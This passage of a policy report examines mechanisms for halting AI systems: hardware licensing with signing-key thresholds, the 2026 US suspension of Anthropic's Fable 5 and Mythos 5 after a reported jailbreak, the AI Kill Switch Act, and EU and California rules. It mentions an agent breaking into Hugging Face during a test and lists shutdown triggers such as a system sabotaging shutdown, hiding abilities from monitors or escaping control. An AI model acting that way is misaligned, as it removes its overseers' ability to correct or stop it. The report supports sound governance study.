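A cap like this would let an overseer halt a large training run while the same chips kept serving customers, which would cost the developer far less than idling the cluster. But the processor can enforce only rules defined in terms of the computation. A model that searches software for security flaws, for example, does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

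Developers could also bind themselves. Petrie and colleagues describe commitments in which an owner locks its own chips into a rule for a fixed period and proves to others that it has done so. For example, two rival developers could each commit to a 90-day cap on training that neither could break early. The cap would then expire without anyone's permission.

### Who can stop a chip and who can restart it

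The rules will need to change as the technology does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a basic arrangement in which a small group of major states or blocs would hold the signing keys, and all of them would have to sign any new rules. Each version would expire after a set time, such as three months, and a chip that had not received a new version by then would lock. If they could not agree on new rules, a majority could extend the old ones.

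The number of signatures determines who can stop the chips. Suppose that n parties hold keys and a licence needs k signatures. Restarting a stopped chip takes k signatures. Stopping it takes enough refusals to leave fewer than k willing signers, which is n − k + 1. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so a scheme that needs one party fewer to stop the chips needs one more to restart them. With five governments, the options include:

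| Signatures a licence needs | Governments that must refuse to stop a chip | Governments that must agree to restart it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

If all five must sign, a single government could demand concessions from the others before agreeing to restart the world's licensed chips. The majority extension in the basic arrangement is meant to prevent this. With five signers, three must refuse for the rules to expire. With only three signers, two are enough, and those two governments could together make demands of the third.

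*International Security Applications* also gives a case for vetoes. If AI development puts everyone at risk, perhaps it should continue only while every major power consents. A veto would be easier to accept if it covered only research chips, not those that run hospitals or power grids.

### When the authority fails

A chip that needs a licence stops working when no licence arrives. The alternative is a chip that keeps running without one. Its owner installs new rules voluntarily or because the law requires it, and an overseer that wants to stop the chip has to act through the owner.

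If the authority loses every copy of its private key, nobody can sign another licence under either design. In the embedded design, the manufacturer builds the public key into the circuits, so nobody can replace it, and every chip that depends on it stops permanently when its allowance runs out. If all of Abilene's chips depended on that key, the loss could approach the $21 billion that its equipment cost, even though nobody had decided to stop them. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could presumably fix this with an update containing a new public key.

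Petrie recommends keeping backups of the key in several places. Sharing control can also help, but only if the scheme still works when some keys are lost. Suppose five parties each have an independent 1% chance of permanently losing their key. If a licence needs all five signatures, the chips have a 4.9% chance of becoming useless. If it needs any three, the chance is about 0.001%.

Chips that run by default would keep working if the key were lost, but nobody could change their rules or withdraw their permission to run. The overseer would have to wait for the owners to replace them, perhaps five years later. Under the first design, losing the key could stop the chips with no way to restart them.

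If a treaty body collapses, the keyholders still have their keys but no longer cooperate. Chips that stop by default would lock within about three months unless enough former members agreed to extend the rules, which might be difficult so soon after a dispute. States that make chips could produce unrestricted replacements, but recovery could be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a new generation of chips takes 2.7 to 3.9 years after launch to replace the old one at the frontier. Chips that run by default would keep working under the last agreed rules, if those rules had no expiry date, but nobody could tighten or relax them.

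*International Security Applications* uses a simple model of two rival powers to ask when such a treaty would hold. Let the value of staying in it be 1 and the value of winning an AI race be w. Let c be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and p the chance that the first side to leave the treaty goes on to win if no catastrophe happens. If losing is worth nothing, neither side gains by leaving as long as

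w × (1 − c) × p < 1

With w at 1.5 and c at 10%, the treaty holds if p is below 74%. If winning is worth twice as much as staying, the limit falls to 56%. The model treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. States would probably prefer defeat to extinction, so real treaties may be somewhat less stable than it predicts.

The chips' design affects p. If the chips only verify compliance, a state can respond to a rival's breach at once by dropping its own restraint. If the chips enforce the rules, a state could still evade them, as with other hardware controls, and would gain a larger lead because its rival's chips would remain bound. The paper therefore predicts that a treaty based on verification alone would be more stable, provided that verification is enough to address the danger. This is a serious argument against giving a treaty body an off-switch, even for people who trust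 the body.

A hostile takeover of the authority is more dangerous when the chips stop by default. Since each licence identifies a particular chip, whoever controlled the keys could license their allies' chips and shut down their opponents'. The rightful authority could undo this if it regained the keys. It might never regain them if the takeover also gave the attackers control of the update process, because Petrie and Aarne's design lets an update change who may approve later updates. A group with enough signatures for one such update could make itself the only signer. Engineers could try to forbid this in a part of the system that no update can alter, but *International Security Applications* describes restrictions on future rules as technically difficult.

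Owners of chips that run by default could decline the usurper's updates, but they could also decline a legitimate emergency limit, which the overseer would then have to enforce through courts and inspectors.

If licences needed signatures from two states at war, each could shut down the other's data centres, including any its armed forces relied on, within days or weeks by refusing to sign. A state that foresaw this would probably keep its military chips out of the scheme or insist that its own signature be enough. *International Security Applications* describes an arrangement in which a licence from any one major state is enough. This protects each major state from the others, but it also means that they cannot stop one another's chips. They could still act together against a company or a smaller state.

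War can also cut a friendly authority off from its own chips. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. But in both of Petrie's basic designs, a chip loses its unused allowance when it loses power. Even after a blackout of a few minutes, every chip in a data centre would need a new licence, or one from its reserve, before it could work again. A chip that runs by default would restart when the power returned.

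A country that lost weeks of computing this way during a war could never recover them. Chips that ran by default would avoid that loss, but a government at war could use them to train a model it would not have risked in peacetime. If the model escaped human control, restoring the licensing system afterwards would not undo that.

Petrie and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a chip without a valid licence falls back to a "baseline" set of permitted uses. Such a chip might work only in small clusters, or run only models that an authority had already approved as safe. A lost key would then end large training runs but leave many services for customers working. The baseline has to be permanent to offer this protection, so an overseer could not withdraw approval from a model that later turned out to be dangerous, or force owners to fix a flaw in the baseline.

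### What exists so far

In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware by how close they were to use. The ratings most relevant here were:

| Mechanism | Rating | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a chip's location with software | Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | Plausible, but with no working prototype |
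| Off-switches in the hardware | Requires R&D | Plausible, but with no working prototype |
| Control of training runs by several parties' signatures | Speculative | A concept with no clear route to building it |

Some of the components needed for chip-enforced licences are already on sale. The H100 starts only with firmware that carries a valid signature, and it has protection against rolling that firmware back to older versions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that requires customers to buy licences to unlock some of a chip's functions. But the paper describes research on licensing for AI chips as "nascent".

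In April 2024 Petrie estimated that a firmware version could be ready within a year, but two years later Ansari found no working prototype of an off-switch. Guarantee processors built into new chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that these processors would displace unrestricted chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them, or between mid-2030 and late 2034 if work starts in December 2026. Devices that a third party could fit to existing servers might arrive sooner.

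Some advocates want governments to start building such a system now. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for halting training runs above a set amount of compute. It would combine offline licensing with a registry of chips, identity checks on large customers and limits on chip production. Licences could renew automatically in normal times, and the authority would withhold renewal in an emergency. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mechanisms are not ready and that the necessary political will may not exist.

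### The dispute over kill switches

Congress is close to requiring something more modest. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that a House committee approved the bill in March 2026, and that the bill would also require manufacturers to report signs of chip diversion and the department to study further safeguards.

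By November the Senate had added the act to its version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to include it in the final version. The act had changed very little, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. If the president signs it by the end of December and the deadline is still 180 days, the requirement will be due by late June 2027.

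Location verification shows an overseer where a chip is but does not stop the chip from working. If the chip had to pass the check to keep working, the check would become an off-switch. Petrie and colleagues point out that whoever ran the servers that confirm a chip's location could then disable the chip by withholding confirmation.

China's internet regulator raised a similar suspicion in July 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that the chips should never have kill switches either, mainly because hackers and hostile governments would find and use any switch built into a chip. He also warned that such switches would damage trust in American technology, and compared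 them to the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s that had built-in government access and turned out to have security flaws.

Offline licensing partly addresses this. The chip holds only a public key, so an attacker who examined it would find no key for signing licences, and there is no shutdown command for a hacker to send. Petrie and colleagues also want the whole FlexHEG design to be open source, which would make the licence check public rather than a secret backdoor. Outside experts would take apart sample chips to check that they match the design.

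But Reber's worry about a single weak point still applies to the authority. An attacker who destroyed its keys, or kept its signing service offline for long enough, could stop every chip that relied on it. Backups and shared keys reduce this risk but don't remove it.

Nvidia's position is also less absolute than the blog post suggests, because the company has restricted what buyers can do with their own chips before. In 2021 it limited how well some of its graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency. However, that restriction applied to one kind of work and did not let an outside authority shut down a customer's data centre.

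Publishing the design does even less to address China's concern. Chinese engineers could inspect it and confirm that it contained no hidden switch, but the United States could still refuse to renew the licences. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disablement, since many states would not accept a foreign government having power over their computers. China could accept the scheme more easily if its own signature were enough to keep its chips running, but then the United States could not use licences to stop them.

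Petrie suggests that manufacturers might accept licensing in return for permission to sell to customers whom export controls now exclude. That incentive looks weaker for sales to China than it did in 2024, because China is already restricting imports of Nvidia chips that the US has approved. A built-in licence requirement would give it another reason to do so.

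## Orders to switch a model off and back on

No AI chip yet needs a fresh licence to keep working, but in June 2026 the US government used a letter to have two advanced AI models taken offline. Their developer, Anthropic, switched them off within five hours of receiving it. One was available to the public again 19 days after the order, and the other returned in stages. This is the clearest case of what a government can undo after it stops an AI system.

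### Models, training runs and sites

A shutdown order may cover a finished model, a training run or a whole site. If it covers a model, the developer stops using it to answer requests. The weights stay in storage, and the chips that ran the model can run an older one or be used for research. To reverse the order, the developer loads the weights again. An order to halt a training run also leaves the chips free for other work, and the developer can later resume from a checkpoint. An order to close a site stops everything there, including models that raise no concern. At the revenue estimated earlier, the operator of a gigawatt site would lose about $1.3 billion in revenue if the site closed for 19 days.

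An overseer that picks the wrong target may leave the danger in place. Customers could reach Fable 5, one of the two models, through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic's own services, so closing a single site would probably not have withdrawn it. The order against the model itself, however, did not stop Anthropic from training a more capable successor on the same chips.

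R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticises the order, arguing that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. Anthropic's servers were such a chokepoint, because users sent requests to the model and never held its weights. The objection is much stronger once someone has published or stolen a model's weights.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

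Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a "jailbreak", a way to get Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and spoke to the treasury secretary the same day. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe.

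Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to obtain a licence, "until further notice", before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The stated worry was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

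The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but they lost access because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), so blocking users in other countries would not have been enough. Because the order took effect immediately, Anthropic suspended access for everyone.

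The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that such a control could deny model access to some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

So a restriction on some users became a worldwide shutdown because the developer had no narrower way to comply. Developers have to build the tools for smaller stops before overseers can order them. If only certain people may use a model, those tools include identity checks, which reduce users' privacy.

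### Two accounts of the danger

Over the following weekend David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's version. He wrote that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Sacks presented the order as a reluctant last resort. A source close to the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause the model, "this would have never happened". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, denied to a House committee that the decision was based on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying it was based on "our evaluation of the risks".

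Officials already distrusted the company. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered an order that some officials already wanted.

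Anthropic replied that it had repeatedly told the government about the planned release and that officials had explicitly approved it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models on the same material, and several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do that too.

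Katie Moussouris, an outside expert and chief executive of Luta Security, largely agreed. She read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents.

Anthropic has the stronger argument about this jailbreak. It named the models and the task it tested, so others can repeat its tests, whereas the government has not published its assessment. If Anthropic's results are correct, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with a model that stayed online. But officials had to decide before most of this evidence existed, and Anthropic itself considered Fable 5 unusually dangerous without its safeguards. Anthropic also expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

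That uncertainty could justify a short stop, but it less clearly justifies an order with no end date. Anthropic had already checked on 12 June that other public models showed the same level of ability. Officials could have repeated the check during a three-day order that expired unless they found something worse.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer can provide these with current methods. If the government had held to that condition, a suspension meant to last until Anthropic fixed a fault would have become permanent.

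Lutnick eased the restrictions in stages. His letter of 26 June let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign employees use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed off for another few days. Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards, but the government allowed it back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

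On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Trusted partners |
| 12 June, evening | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Cleared for approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | A set of US organisations, while talks continued on the other partners |

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions for the return, taken from a letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

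Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It promised to give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Some of these promises built on earlier cooperation, so the order was not the only reason for them. But Anthropic made them while it needed an official's permission to sell its best product, and the promises cover models that did not yet exist.

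### What the suspension cost

Anthropic got its models back undamaged because the weights had never left its control. The service was slightly worse because the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which Anthropic sent to the older Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained of worse performance within days. Some of Mythos 5's partners had to wait longer, including those outside the United States.

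Nobody has published the total cost of the suspension, but a rough upper limit is $3.5 billion. That is what Anthropic would have lost if revenue from all its products had stopped for 19 days, at the third-quarter 2026 average of about $185 million a day. The real loss was surely far smaller, because Anthropic kept selling every other model and could still earn money from its chips. It also made an operating profit in the second quarter, when nearly all of the suspension took place.

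The timing also limited the disruption, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and few businesses can have depended on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised customers to find software that called the suspended models and reroute it, but warned that a replacement might need its own legal and technical checks. The same order would have disrupted far more after a year of use, so an overseer that is going to stop a model does the least harm by acting before release or soon after.

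Even so, some customers claimed serious harm. Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes AI tools for lawyers, said that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, according to TechSpot. Restoring a model does not bring back a customer that failed during the suspension. The reported terms for the model's return included no compensation.

Suppose the suspension cost Anthropic and its customers $500 million. It would have been worth that if it removed a 1% chance of a cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage. Officials who feared for the financial system might well have believed on 12 June that the chance was that high. But this calculation depends on how much of the danger the order removed. If attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, the order removed almost none of it and was a waste, even if it was cheap and fully reversible.

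Some effects continued after the order ended. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the government's request. European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own models. Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that the government might take similar action again, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026).

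### Who could end it

Anthropic switched the models off in less than five hours, but the public waited about 100 times as long to get Fable 5 back. The technical work of restoring it took about a day after Lutnick agreed. Negotiations and building and testing the new classifier took up the rest of the time.

Lutnick could both impose and lift the order. Kessler told the House committee that the Commerce Department can send this kind of letter without the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. Creating the licence requirement was therefore easier than obtaining a licence under it. Lutnick avoided that review by writing two more letters. Having one decision-maker made the return quicker than it might have been, but it left Anthropic dependent on the goodwill of an official who had no deadline for deciding. Representative Gregory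 Meeks complained at the hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy in private letters to single companies.

Legion sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left the court little time to rule.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. The main dispute is whether someone who prompts a model and receives an answer has been given the model's technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch, because the user never sees the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the order contradicted three of the bureau's own advisory opinions on remote access to software. The order also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular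 countries, but applied to foreigners from every country.

The government could make two arguments in reply. First, a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers, so access may amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Second, an answer that explains how to build a cyberweapon might count as controlled technology. Rozenshtein finds the second argument plausible for dangerous answers, but thinks a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's filters did not work. The Harvard essay objects that the order named the models, not any particular output.

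Because the order ended so quickly, these questions remain open and the government can use the same power again. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools" it can use if they ignore the voluntary process for releasing new models. A short suspension is less disruptive than a long one, but it is more likely to end before a judge can decide whether it was lawful.

Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favouritism. The company repeated in its 12 June statement that such a power should exist under a transparent statutory process. Members of Congress proposed one in July.

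### What would trigger the AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to stop their models and let the secretary of homeland security order them to use it. The secretary would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

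The power depends on a "covered incident", and the secretary must determine that one has already occurred. The bill lists four:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
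- It escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

This trigger is wide for a model that misbehaves on its own, but much narrower for misuse. An AI agent that ignored its operator's instructions while managing a power station would qualify even if it did no damage. If a user got a model to explain how to attack a bank, the secretary would probably have to wait for $100 million of damage, unless the model had also concealed something or escaped control.

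Under the bill, incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. That exception might exclude both events the sponsors cite as reasons for the bill. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 when they found the jailbreak, and nobody has reported any harm from it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agent reached another company's computers, but the bill does not settle the point.

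### Which systems the bill covers

The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 17 days on 100,000 chips.

The revenue test could exempt new models, because a model has earned nothing in the year before its release. If the test applies to each model separately, Fable 5 would have been exempt until at least January 2027, although its release was one of the sponsors' reasons for writing the bill. A court might instead add up the revenue from all of a company's large models. The secretary could also remove the exemption when updating these definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

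The bill would give the secretary even less power over a model still in training, because the company does not yet offer it to anyone. The secretary could order any "proportionate" action after an incident, which, read broadly, might include pausing the training of a related model. But the actions the bill lists are stopping inference, cutting off users, suspending particular accounts or patterns of use, and shutting the system down. The bill would not clearly let the government stop a training run before it produced a dangerous model, or close a cluster.

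When the secretary writes the rules for orders against finished models, the bill encourages considering a graduated system under which a developer could slow the model, limit its share of compute, disable one ability or move users to an earlier version. Anthropic did something like the last of these when it sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The ability to suspend particular accounts might also have let Anthropic comply with a narrower order in June, if it knew which accounts belonged to foreigners.

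### Reversing an order under the bill

The bill requires a developer under an order to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. This provision does the most to make a shutdown reversible. It also gives investigators evidence and might prevent a developer from destroying a model to hide what went wrong.

The procedure for lifting an order is much weaker. The developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the bill treats the request as denied. The developer also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court, and only the developer can ask for this review, so a customer like Legion could not.

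The text sets no expiry date for orders and no test a developer could meet to have one lifted. In Anthropic's case, the time to petition would have run out on 14 June, and an unanswered petition would have counted as refused by 19 June at the latest. The new classifier was ready about 11 days after that. The company could then have shown that it had fixed the fault, but it would have had no right to a new decision. It could still have asked informally, as it actually did.

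Treating silence as a refusal does at least let the developer know the outcome within a week and argue its case in court. A better default would be for the order to lapse after, say, 14 days unless the secretary renewed it and gave reasons. The bill could also let the developer petition again whenever it had new evidence. Neither change would delay the first order in an emergency.

After notice and a hearing, a company that defied an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million a day for other violations. Because $20 million is only about 11% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter, a company that expected to lose most of its sales by complying might prefer the fine. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, and that threat would probably matter more than the fine.

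The bill would not restrict the power the Commerce Department used in June, because it amends the Homeland Security Act, not export law. The government could still send a letter without a petition, a deadline or a report to Congress. Officials who could use either law might well prefer export law because it requires less procedure.

### Support and prospects in Congress

Groups that campaign on AI safety support the bill. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Rep. Ted Lieu's office quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who argues that developers who can reliably stop their systems will release them faster and win more customers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI notes that no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a system that escapes control. The office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86%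 of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. The poll concerns the general idea, which is easier to support than a particular procedure.

Anthropic's quick response in June suggests that developers can already stop a model that does not resist. The requirement would matter more for a model that copied itself elsewhere or interfered with the people trying to stop it, but the rule alone would not guarantee that a shutdown worked in those cases. The bill does require the government to verify, by audit or inspection, that the developer carried out an order.

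Opposition in Washington has mostly been to AI regulation in general. In September President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Kessler told the House committee in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

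In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, and told Bloomberg Government it could. If Congress does not, he will have to introduce it again. He will be in a stronger position then, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus and their party takes control of the House in January.

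### The European power to recall a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can do this before any incident has occurred. It may also ask for a smaller measure, such as a fix for a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed.

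Before any such request, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the most powerful models offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Anthropic reached a similar agreement with Lutnick, but only after the shutdown, and he kept the right to reverse it if circumstances changed.

A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion, equal to 100 days of the highest penalty in the American bill. The act as passed in 2024 allowed these fines from August 2026, and the EU's Court of Justice can review them.

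Article 93 sets no expiry date for a restriction and no test for lifting one, which is also the main weakness of the American bill. Article 93 has a different reach from the bill, since the Commission can keep a model off the European market but the provider could still serve it elsewhere. Neither a restriction nor a recall would remove the model from the cluster that trained it.

### Orders that reach training

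Another American bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than Lieu's. Introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. The secretary could then act before a model was finished or had earned anything, so a short suspension that turned out to be a mistake could be reversed with little loss. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September the bill was waiting in the Energy and Commerce Committee and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

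In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated both AI training and the clusters themselves. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. When deciding whether to order a shutdown, the developer would have had to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

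The bill gave no agency an emergency power to order a shutdown. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law and asked a court for an injunction. A lawsuit would have been slower than Lutnick's letter, but a judge would have heard both sides, usually before the developer had to stop anything.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting. Lieu's bill also has a $100 million threshold, so the first objection applies to it too, although its list of incidents at least refers to what a system has done.

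SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that rent out large clusters. A cluster counted if its theoretical peak was at least 10²⁰ operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at the precision commonly used for training. Abilene has about ten times that. When a customer rented enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer and be able to shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models. An operator with that ability could stop one customer's work without interrupting the others, even if that customer refused to cooperate.

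## Cutting the electricity to a data centre

If a developer ignored an order to stop and the operator of its data centre would not step in, officials might turn to the data centre's electricity supplier. A utility can disconnect a large site within seconds, without help from anyone inside the building. But the machines may well keep running, because data centres have backup generators. American officials would also struggle to find a law that allows this, since legislators wrote the existing powers for electricity shortages.

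### Leaving the grid without stopping

A large data centre draws power from high-voltage lines through a substation, where the utility can break the connection by opening switches called circuit breakers. The utility takes instructions from a regional grid operator, which keeps supply and demand in balance. One such operator, PJM Interconnection, has over 67 million customers in the District of Columbia and all or part of 13 states. In a severe shortage, PJM tells utilities to cut off some of their customers, and national reliability standards require it to have a plan for this.

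For PJM, disconnecting a data centre is a way to save grid power while the data centre keeps running. In *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*, written on PJM's behalf during unusually hot weather in May, Bryson (2026) asked the energy secretary to let utilities disconnect data centres, which would then switch automatically to their backup generators.

Batteries usually power the site briefly while the generators start. After that, the site can run for as long as it has fuel. A 100-megawatt site whose diesel generators burn 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour needs 27,000 litres an hour, or about 650,000 litres a day, which is nearly 20 tanker loads. If officials could stop the deliveries, the site would shut down once its tanks ran dry. Gas turbines fed by a pipeline, like the backup turbines planned for Abilene, don't depend on such deliveries.

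Some sites barely depend on the grid. SpaceXAI's turbines at Southaven were its main source of power there, and about a third of announced US projects include plans to generate their own power. Other sites connect directly to a power plant. Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order on Data Center Co-Location in PJM Region* describes the rules for these "co-located" sites set out in December 2025 by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission and wholesale electricity. FERC defines a co-located site as one on the generator's side of the point where the plant meets the grid. Opening the breaker at that point disconnects both the plant and the data centre from the grid, but may leave them connected to each other.

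Cutting the electricity might work better against a training run than against a service for customers. A training run can resume from a checkpoint after losing power, so an operator has less reason to pay for enough generators to carry the whole training load. If the generators cover only part of a site, the operator will probably keep the customer services running and let the training stop. The cut would then help an overseer who wants to halt a training run, but not one who wants to shut down a finished model.

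### Texas and the remote switch

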